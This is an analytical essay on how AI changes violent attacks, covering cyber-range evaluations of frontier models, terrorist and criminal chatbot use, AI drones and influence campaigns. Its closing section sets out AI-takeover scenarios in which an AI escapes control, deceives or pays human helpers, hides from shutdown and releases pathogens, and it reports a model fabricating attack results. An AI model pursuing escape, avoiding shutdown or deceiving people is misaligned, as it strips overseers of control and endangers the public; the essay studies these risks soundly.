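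In the chain-of-steps model, small improvements can change such results greatly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an AI model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to complete the attack 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to complete it 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an AI model can often retry one that fails, but a small gain in reliability can still double the number of completed attacks.

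AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the figure was 16 minutes. If this length doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d)

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports a drop in its estimate of how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks AI can complete autonomously to double. The estimate fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, a task length of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to just over an hour and a half at the faster one.

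Mythos Preview and another new model, GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, so the test could no longer measure how good it was. AISI says it is unclear whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI has human timings for only a few of the longest tasks. It also limits how much text a model can process, which makes models comparable but understates what they can do.

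### The Critical level and a harder range

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

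This is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and an outside test was more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra's success rate at evading detection was 52%, barely above the 51% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Irregular may disagree partly because they used different targets and defined "hardened" differently.

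AISI published a stronger result in December. It had spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, with better security than its earlier ranges and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did.

| Range | Model | Reported | Attempts that succeeded |
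|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

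The numbers of attempts on Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The five-hour run in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI was particularly struck that both models did original research to get past obstacles, which it had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

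### How a range differs from a defended network

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to investigate suspicious activity. It was also small, with no real users or cloud services, and it lacked one important security feature because that feature didn't work properly in the simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the models ran without the safeguards that apply to the public versions.

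A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords but skipped part of the work of breaking in. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once partly inside a network than of whether it can get that far.

A security team matters because it has more time to notice a longer attack. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance (an invented figure) of catching an intruder each hour. The chance that an attack lasting t hours goes unnoticed is 0.9ᵗ, which is about 1% for GPT-6 Astra's median run, 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and 57% for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. A faster model could therefore be much more dangerous even if it were no better at hiding, unless its speed made it easier to notice.

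Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Both points can be true because security varies between organisations. Large banks employ people to watch their networks around the clock, while a small hospital or a town's water company may not.

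Safeguards also make the public versions of these models less useful to attackers, but open-weight models are not far behind, and anyone can download one, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed ones had four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, models as capable as GPT-6 Astra could be freely available in the first half of 2027. AISI cautions that it may not hold, because the estimate doesn't show whether open-weight developers can match the most recent jumps in capability. Both kinds of model are already cheap to run. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with a closed model and $1.19 with an open-weight one, although the open-weight model did not get as far.

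AI reduces the cost of hacking expertise, much as assumed in the cost model. Whether that draws attackers away from guns and bombs depends on what they can do once they breach a system.

### From a breach to a death

A data thief has succeeded once they copy the files, but for a hacker who wants to kill people, more has to happen after the breach. The attack has to stop a service people depend on, the backup arrangements have to fail, and someone has to come to harm before the service returns.

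Cyberattacks cause deaths most readily in hospitals. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared American hospitals hit by ransomware with similar hospitals that were not. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so the full toll was presumably higher. Even so, the gunman at the Pulse nightclub killed 49 people in one night, which is within the range estimated for Medicare patients over six years of ransomware attacks.

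Deaths from a cyberattack on a hospital are also hard to trace. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals then postponed more than 10,000 appointments. A year later, one hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death. A study of hospital records by Saira Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no significant increase in deaths when the WannaCry malware hit English hospitals in 2017. During an attack, staff can often go back to paper, postpone less urgent work and send ambulances elsewhere.

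Cyberattacks on infrastructure, such as those that briefly blacked out parts of Ukraine, have mostly caused inconvenience and expense. A ransomware attack in May 2021 led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days, which caused shortages and panic buying but no known deaths. More recently, Engadget reports, an AI-powered hack took down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

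Cyberattacks can, however, cause enormous financial damage. In 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine, and it spread around the world. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion, roughly 18 times that of the 1993 World Trade Center bomb. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that a 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion. Cyberattacks were already causing financial losses comparable to those from bombs before AI could do much of the work of an attack.

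### From a changed mind to a death

Persuasion can kill only if the person persuaded does something dangerous, which usually requires a weapon. *Killer Apps* describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot about his plan to attack the British royal family. The chatbot replied that getting inside Windsor Castle was "not impossible" and encouraged him to find a way. Chail took a crossbow there on Christmas Day 2021, and police arrested him. Prosecutors argued that the chatbot had reinforced his intentions, but one case can't show whether he would have gone without it. Nobody had designed the chatbot to incite him.

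The Rwandan genocide of 1994 is a much stronger example of propaganda leading to violence. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive a radio station calling for the killing of Tutsi with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts caused about a tenth of the participation in the violence. Many of the killers used machetes and clubs. But soldiers and militias were already organising the massacres, and a foreign propagandist with a persuasive chatbot would rarely find such favourable conditions.

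In cases like these, persuasion and conventional weapons are complements. More effective incitement would increase demand for guns and knives, whereas we would expect demand to fall if information were replacing physical force.

Many attackers who use persuasion don't want anyone to die. A government that wants a rival state to elect a friendlier president may need to sway only a small share of voters, and a lasting shift of 1.9 points could decide a close election if the campaign reached enough people. Guns would be poorly suited to that goal, so cheaper persuasion wouldn't reduce their use much.

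### Which attackers would switch

Attackers would substitute hacking for shooting only where both serve the same aim. Suppose AI raises the chance of breaching a hospital's network from 10% to 90%. If a breach has a 10% chance of causing a serious outage, and a serious outage kills two people on average, the expected deaths per attempt rise from 0.02 to 0.18. Suppose also that 80% of attempted shootings succeed and each success kills two people, for an expected 1.6 deaths per attempt. Even with AI's help, a hacking attempt would then cause only about a ninth as many expected deaths as an attempted shooting, so someone who wants to kill would still be more effective with a gun.

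For an extortionist who demands £1 million and gets it after 30% of breaches, the same improvement raises the expected income per attempt from £30,000 to £270,000. All these figures are invented, but they show how AI could make extortion much more profitable while barely changing what a terrorist would choose.

The comparison could change if hacking became more physically destructive. AI models have already solved Cooling Tower, a test on a simulated industrial network, but the simulation lacks the mechanical safety devices and human operators that keep real equipment from failing dangerously.

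Attacking many targets at once might matter more. Patients usually survive an attack on one hospital partly because another hospital can take them. If a group could use AI to disable every hospital in a city on the same day, ambulances would have nowhere to take patients, and deaths could rise much faster than the number of breaches. Past hospital attacks would then be a poor guide, because most were carried out by criminals who wanted money and had no reason to maximise deaths.

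## How attackers have used AI so far

Attackers have used AI to plan raids, guide drones, break into computer networks and spread propaganda. The physical attacks on record used conventional weapons, and nobody has publicly confirmed an AI-assisted biological attack. In many cases we know only that an attacker consulted a chatbot, and an attacker who asked one about explosives might have built the same bomb without it.

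### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of a violent group using AI is Juelich's July 2026 report on Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. It draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both main factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival JAS, and ADF Magazine reports that they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Their accounts cover 2023 to about mid-2025, so the chatbots they describe were much weaker than today's.

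Boko Haram takes many of its weapons from the Nigerian army. When fighters captured an unfamiliar weapon, commanders used to wait for a trainer or for advice from Islamic State contacts. *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) describes how chatbots removed that delay. Commanders could type in a weapon's model and serial number and find out how to maintain it. They also asked about explosives, logistics and tactics, and used AI after failed attacks to work out what had gone wrong.

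Both factions set up special units to do this. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the units had between five and 20 people, who questioned the models and passed the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists brought laptops and taught the units to use them, and one training session drew 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Ordinary fighters generally had no access because the leaders did not trust them. The Islamic State's bombs got worse in Mosul as its engineers died, but a group that keeps some of its expertise in a shared chatbot account might recover from such losses more quickly.

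Some of the reported gains were tactical. One former fighter recalled that the group once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. Others used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over the trenches that protected army bases. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former member says in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but the group still did a lot of trial and error. Interviewees also described deaths in explosives experiments that followed a chatbot's instructions. It is unclear whether the instructions were wrong or the fighters made mistakes.

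### How far to trust the testimony

Interviews are probably the only way to learn most of this, and Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade before people would talk to her about it. But former members may misremember, play down their own part or credit AI with something a foreign trainer taught them. The 57 interviews were with only 27 people, several of whom may have described the same events, so they are not 57 independent accounts.

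Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. In the podcast, she says that even when a group becomes more powerful, too many other factors could be responsible to confidently credit AI.

Her best evidence that AI mattered concerns drones. ISWAP members told her they had experimented with armed drones for a long time, searched the internet and received help from abroad, but that AI gave them the specific answers they needed to succeed. They had already tried other sources of advice, which makes this more convincing than a case where someone asked a chatbot first. But it is still their own explanation of their success, and years of practice may have mattered just as much.

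Researchers who rely on public material report less advanced uses of AI. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication". Juelich thinks outsiders have paid too much attention to propaganda because it is visible online, whereas a commander who asks AI about a captured gun leaves nothing for them to find.

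Boko Haram may also be ahead of other groups. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar who recently visited Somalia, thinks the jihadist group al-Shabaab is somewhat behind it. American air strikes have made al-Shabaab wary of phones and the internet, and it is busy learning to use drones. Juelich suspects Islamic State has given its other branches similar AI training, but this is an inference from how the network usually shares skills.

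Bacon thinks AI's effect is largely incremental, improving some activities of some groups by perhaps 5% to 20%. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, similarly calls AI a "force multiplier" that is less likely to produce new types of attack.

Small improvements in attackers' capabilities can add many deaths in a large conflict. ASIS International estimates that the conflict involving Boko Haram has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, or roughly 2,000 a year, counting those killed by every side. If AI made such a conflict 5% deadlier, it would add about 100 deaths a year. By comparison, Binder's figures for CBRN terrorism average about 16 deaths a year worldwide.

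Juelich's interviews also offer evidence on whether biological attacks are rare because groups lack the means or the desire. She writes that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Its leaders had apparently discussed biological weapons and believed they could not obtain them. According to Juelich, they disagreed about releasing such a weapon, not about acquiring one. So lack of means seems to have been one obstacle, but some leaders might have refused to use a biological weapon even if they had one.

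### Individual attackers and their chatbots

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information along with warnings against illegal activity. The police evidence does not show that ChatGPT made a difference, since Livelsberger had years of military training and could have used a search engine.

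A similar case followed in May, when Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. In a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the FBI said that Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research explosives. He also needed bomb-making material, and the complaint said that the alleged accomplice had shipped him large amounts of it.

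The evidence of AI use is thinner for the car bomb that killed more than a dozen people near Delhi's Red Fort on 10 November 2025. A week later, India's National Investigation Agency accused an associate of the bomber of modifying drones and trying to build rockets. The agency did not mention AI in that early statement, so we can't tell from it whether a chatbot contributed to the bombing.

*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports more than 30 public cases recorded by July 2026 in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were "linked to" more than 70 deaths.

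Saying that 70 deaths are "linked to" AI does not mean that those people would be alive if the attackers had had no access to it. For example, a study by the Middle East Media Research Institute includes the 2025 truck attack in New Orleans among three prominent cases of AI use, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). The attacker, who killed 14 people, had scouted the area with smart glasses, but a phone camera could have recorded the same streets.

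The number of cases is also growing. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, examine plots that involved commercial AI tools. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* quotes their publication, Militant Wire, on a "notable rise" in such incidents that year, and lists cases in the United States, Canada, Israel and Finland. We should expect some rise even if AI doesn't help attackers, because AI use is growing generally. Suppose a country has 100 violent plots a year and plotters use chatbots as often as anyone else. If chatbot use rises from 10% to 40% of the population, police will find chat logs in 40 cases instead of 10, even if the number of plots and deaths stays the same.

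To show that AI mattered, investigators would need evidence that the attacker acted on its answers and could not easily have got them elsewhere. Comparing the plot with similar ones that did not involve AI would also help. Police rarely need any of this for a conviction, so court records may never show whether AI made a difference.

Tech Against Terrorism also gave 27 AI models almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses and found that about a third of the responses offered usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. Nobody tried to carry out the advice, so the test doesn't show what people could do with it.

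The gap in refusals could affect which weapon an attacker chooses. In the cost model, refusing to help with explosives keeps bombs relatively hard to make, and an attacker who cannot get help with a bomb may settle for a gun or a knife. I expect the effect to be small for knives, since few people need advice on how to use one.

### AI inside the weapon

In Nigeria, AI helped people use their weapons, but in Ukraine, engineers have built it into small attack drones. A pilot normally steers such a drone by radio, and jamming can cut the link as the drone approaches its target. With AI guidance, the pilot selects a target and the software steers the rest of the way.

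The defence analyst Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of a drone attack from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If each drone succeeds or fails independently, the average number needed per hit is 1 divided by the success rate. An army would therefore need 6.7 drones per hit at 15% and 1.3 at 75%, about a fifth as many.

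Bondar's numbers are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled comparison. Weather, jamming and the type of target all affect a drone's chances of success, and the other side adapts. Still, an improvement of this size would clearly be amplification and would give an army reason to buy more of these drones.

Armies also use AI to choose targets. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His account relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the army had used Lavender's lists to decide whom to bomb. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence. If the officers were right, AI sped up a bombing campaign by removing some of the slow human work of finding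 targets.

Armed groups have fewer resources, but they have adopted drones too. Acts Social's *Digital Shadows* describes an April attack in which ISWAP sent four drones carrying grenades against a military base in Borno, north-east Nigeria. It calls this the group's first direct drone attack. Nothing suggests that the drones steered themselves.

Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, expects that to change. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026), he argues that AI will let small groups carry out precise attacks from a distance, probably with drones, and that such attacks are likely within the next few years. A model too crude for the war in Ukraine could be good enough for terrorists. Armies hesitate to use autonomous weapons that might hit the wrong person, but many terrorists would accept that risk. Terrorists also tend to attack civilians,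 who lack the camouflage and jamming equipment of soldiers at the front.

Fishman thinks AI companies are right to worry about biology, but he complains that people focus on how much destruction AI could enable and neglect what terrorists might do with a little more precision. He does not say that small attacks are likelier than mass killing. Many groups limit their violence because they want political influence, and killing one well-chosen official may serve them better than killing a thousand strangers. He compares AI with the AK-47 rifle, which changed politics by spreading widely rather than by killing on a huge scale.

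Fishman's argument is plausible but mostly a forecast. He wrote most of the article in late 2024, and he discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers. The technology he describes exists, but I know of no confirmed terrorist attack in which a drone, rather than a person, selected the victim.

AI can also make conventional attacks harder. According to Bacon, Somalia's government has installed AI-supported cameras across Mogadishu that track vehicles, number plates and drivers, and this has greatly reduced al-Shabaab's use of vehicle bombs in the capital. Over the same years, the group has been learning from Yemen's Houthis how to use drones. Bacon does not say that the cameras caused the interest in drones, but research on metal detectors would lead us to expect this pattern. If the two are connected, AI has contributed to substitution by helping the defenders,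 and the substitution has been from one conventional weapon to another.

### Spies and extortionists

The best-known AI-assisted cyberattack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and reported that November. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them.

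Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through stolen data. It also made things up, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

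This case is much stronger evidence of AI doing an attacker's work than a chat log about explosives. Anthropic could see the requests and what its model did with them. But outsiders have had to trust most of the company's account, because it did not publish the technical traces that defenders would normally use to check it. China's government rejected the accusation. No one knows how many of the same organisations the group could have breached with its usual methods.

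Criminals have used the same tool. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one hacker had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it unless they paid. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000, though Anthropic did not say how much the victims paid. If AI makes skilled labour cheaper, we would expect to see one person attack this many targets in a short time.

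Cybercrime as a whole seems to have changed less. Glazzard and colleagues report that criminals' adoption of generative AI has not yet significantly disrupted the cybercrime ecosystem. Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas, who studied discussions in online criminal communities in 2026, also found little sign of a transformation. In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI said attackers were adding AI to their old methods to work faster, but were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

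One reason may be that criminals could already buy expertise cheaply. Long before chatbots existed, a would-be extortionist could rent ransomware, buy stolen passwords and pay someone else to launder the money. In the cost model, AI saves such a person less than it saves someone who would otherwise have to learn to hack. Criminals may also talk about only some of what they do, since skilled hackers have little reason to share a profitable new technique on a forum.

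These judgements could quickly become outdated, because most of the evidence predates April 2026, when AISI first saw a model take over its simulated company network from start to finish. But nothing on record suggests that the spies or extortionists would otherwise have used physical weapons. They appear to have used AI to amplify the kinds of cyberattack they already carried out.

### Propaganda and influence campaigns

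Terrorist groups and their supporters started using AI for propaganda early, mainly to translate material and produce images, audio and artificial news presenters. How much they use it depends partly on the media operations they already have. According to Bacon, the Islamic State's Afghan branch wants a wider audience and uses AI to reach people in new languages more often than al-Shabaab, whose media operation already works well in four languages.

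Some online supporters objected that AI was un-Islamic because developers had trained it on Western voices and faces. This fits the suspicion that machine-made propaganda could make people respect a group less, although others still used it. Glazzard and colleagues cite a description of terrorists' efforts so far as "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact". Juelich does not see groups sending automated, personalised messages to vulnerable people on anything like the scale now possible.

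States and commercial firms have run larger campaigns. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (a campaign that stays within one community on one platform) to 6 (one that provokes a policy change or incites violence). None scored above 2, the level for a campaign that has either appeared on several platforms or spread beyond its original community on one platform, but not both.

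An operation that Anthropic reported in April 2025 did a little better. A firm that sold political influence to several clients used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply to a real person's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral.

People can interact with a comment without changing their minds. Suppose 50,000 people each saw one comment, and it moved their opinion by a tenth of a point (an invented figure) on a 100-point scale. The 14-minute conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved people by about 13 points each, so about 385 of them would have had the same total effect. The people running the fake accounts therefore used AI to reach a large audience, which it did only moderately well, and made little use of its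 strength in long arguments.

Reports by AI companies probably underestimate the reach of the most successful campaigns. A company may close an account before a campaign spreads, and it can't score an operation it doesn't detect. But if AI had already made mass persuasion easy, we would expect at least some of the campaigns that companies caught to have reached a large audience.

### No confirmed biological attack

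I know of no public case of someone using AI to help carry out a biological attack. In September 2026, Juelich said of AI-assisted bioweapons that "we are not there yet", and she considers chemical weapons the more realistic danger for now.

This absence tells us less than it seems to, because biological attacks were rare to begin with. Binder's database has 28 attacks or attempted attacks with biological agents over 35 years, or 0.8 a year. At that rate we would expect about 3.2 in the four years since ChatGPT's release. If a quarter of the attackers had consulted AI, we would expect only 0.8 AI-assisted cases, and the chance of seeing none at all would be

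e^(−0.8) ≈ 45%

So even if biological attackers consulted chatbots fairly often, there would be a nearly even chance that we had no example of it. But a tenfold increase in such attacks would be hard to miss, and we can be fairly confident it hasn't happened.

Earlier cases offer a more useful warning than the last four years. Bacon asks what Aum Shinrikyo, or al-Qaeda when it was experimenting with poison gas in Afghanistan, could have done with AI. Both already had the intent and some scientific ability. She is not worried that most groups will seek these weapons. A group like Aum Shinrikyo or al-Qaeda might not appear in any public record until it attacked.

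### What the record misses

Each kind of attack leaves different evidence. Propaganda is public, so researchers can count it within hours. Police who arrest a lone attacker can often get his chat history, but the messages may not appear in court for months or years. In an insurgency, there may be no investigation. Juelich's study came out about a year after the most recent events it covers, and AI models improved greatly in that time.

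Police often announce foiled bombings, but failed hacks are easier to miss. Someone who spends months failing to grow a pathogen can quietly give up, and successful espionage is meant to stay hidden. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of attackers' AI use that goes into propaganda and amateur bomb plots, and understates the share that goes into spying, insurgency and abandoned biological work.

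AI companies see more than the police do, but each sees only its own users. Boko Haram members named six AI products, so any one company could have seen only part of what the group was doing. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert quoted by the Washington Examiner, has proposed a centre where companies and intelligence agencies could combine their information. No company can monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

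When an AI company notices a disturbing conversation, it may be unable to tell whether the user is about to act, and it is even less able to judge how much its model helped. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account over violent content but did not alert the police, because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February.

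The ratings in this table refer to the evidence that AI made a difference, which is often much weaker than the evidence that someone used it.

| Attack type | Best-documented use | Strength of evidence that AI mattered | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombings and raids by armed groups | Boko Haram's AI units | Moderate: detailed first-hand accounts, but no comparison without AI | Impossible to separate from the rest of the conflict |
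| Attacks by individuals | Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers' questions to chatbots | Weak: police established use, not effect | More than 70 deaths in cases linked to AI; AI's contribution unknown |
| Military drones | Guidance to the target in Ukraine | Fairly strong: a clear mechanism and large estimated gains | Many casualties from drones; AI's share unknown |
| Cyberattack | Espionage campaign against about 30 organisations | Fairly strong that AI did most of the work; weak that the attacks needed it | A small number of breaches; no known deaths |
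| Persuasion | Networks of fake accounts run with AI | Moderate for output, weak for changed opinions | Little measured reach |
| Biological attack | No confirmed attack | None | None known |

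## Scenarios in which an AI system is the attacker

Unlike the human attackers described so far, an AI system can't pick up a knife. It would have to hire or deceive a gunman to carry out a gun attack, so in the cost model it would turn to hacking and persuasion first. These informational attacks would add to the violence that people already commit rather than substitute for it, because an AI attacker has no earlier use of guns to give up.

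Most people who write about AI takeover expect such an attack to become physical. Their scenarios begin with persuasion, hacking and money and end in mass death or physical control, so the AI has to gain physical capacity in between.

### Borrowed hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an early scenario of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In it, an AI works out how proteins fold and orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories by email. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to combine them. The molecules form a crude machine that builds better ones, until the AI can reshape the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Yudkowsky guesses this might take about a week. He stresses that he made the scenario up and that a smarter mind would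 find a better route.

In this scenario, the AI gains physical capacity very early, through one duped person and a courier. The final weapon fits best among the unknown future weapons that the United Nations left room for in 1948, since it is neither conventional nor clearly biological. AI has become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins since the scenario was written, but no such machine has followed. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, because no superintelligent AI has tried, but it suggests that the steps after protein prediction are the hard ones.

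Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to do without superintelligence. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, he assumes AI systems about as capable as skilled humans and asks how many there could be. He supposes that training the first one takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for

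10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is the same as 300 million copies for one year, more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. If each copy took 100 times as much computing power to run, there would be only 3 million.

Humans could still switch off the servers, so the copies would first need a safe place to run, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". A human ally might rent or buy the property with money the AIs had earned from trading, so the authorities would find it hard to recognise. Once they had this base, the AIs would build factories, robots and weapons, possibly including biological ones. In another version, people have already put AI systems in charge of military drones, so the attackers start with weapons. Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs would attack, and he calls his account of how they might avoid shutdown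 speculative.

### Scenarios that end with a pathogen

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a longer story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, gets money and human helpers, and eventually spreads a disease. The disease leaves the survivors dependent on AI to develop treatments and to replace the workers who have died.

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that an AI could affect the physical world even though it is software. It compares an AI with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and notes that an AI could often get help just by asking. It cites a language model that drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist, and the many users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot that had flattered them.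 Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could take over robots but may not need any, since a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

The examples show that software can get people to go somewhere or take its side. But attending a parade takes little effort, and none of those people knowingly helped with a crime. The claim about two assistants goes much further. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better than novices without it. That result doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, but it doesn't refute it either, because they have in mind far more capable systems and perhaps trained assistants.

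In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, governments give AI systems the physical means to act. In one of its two endings, the United States does not slow AI development. AI systems gain influence by being useful and persuasive, while the United States and China race to build robots and automated factories for them. The AIs release biological weapons only once the robot economy no longer needs people, and drones then kill the survivors. *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, a critique of the scenario, points out that this ending depends on robots and argues that people can and must refuse to build them.

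Biological weapons would suit an AI attacker better than they suit most humans. Olvera argued against them on the grounds that nobody can aim a virus or easily protect their own side from it. An AI system can't catch a disease, and an epidemic wouldn't damage the power stations and computers it depends on. An epidemic could still destroy the attacker by killing the people who keep those machines running, which is why *AI 2027* has robots in place before the attack.

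### Would an AI attacker build an army?

Some researchers expect a more military kind of attack. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger start from the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. They argue that an AI whose goals covered the whole Earth would come into conflict with its creators, governments and rival AI projects, and would need the means to defeat them even if its final goal were benevolent.

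Militarization here means creating anything that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation. That can include cyberattacks and fake news as well as tanks, so much of the argument is compatible with the other scenarios.

Turchin and Denkenberger predict that if one AI improves much faster than its rivals, it might win with small, subtle tools. If progress is slower, several AIs of similar strength may face each other, and they expect such AIs to invest in more destructive hardware. They calculate that if 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random times within a year, the first two would finish about eight hours apart. They acknowledge that most AI teams are not trying to build this kind of system, and with ten teams the average gap would be more than a month.

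An early AI under time pressure might also choose crude methods because they take less planning. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it could provoke a nuclear war, make a fairly simple biological weapon or release a computer virus that attacks robots, none of which is a conventional weapon. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, they conclude that different types of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI power, so an AI attacker's choice of weapon may depend on how powerful it is.

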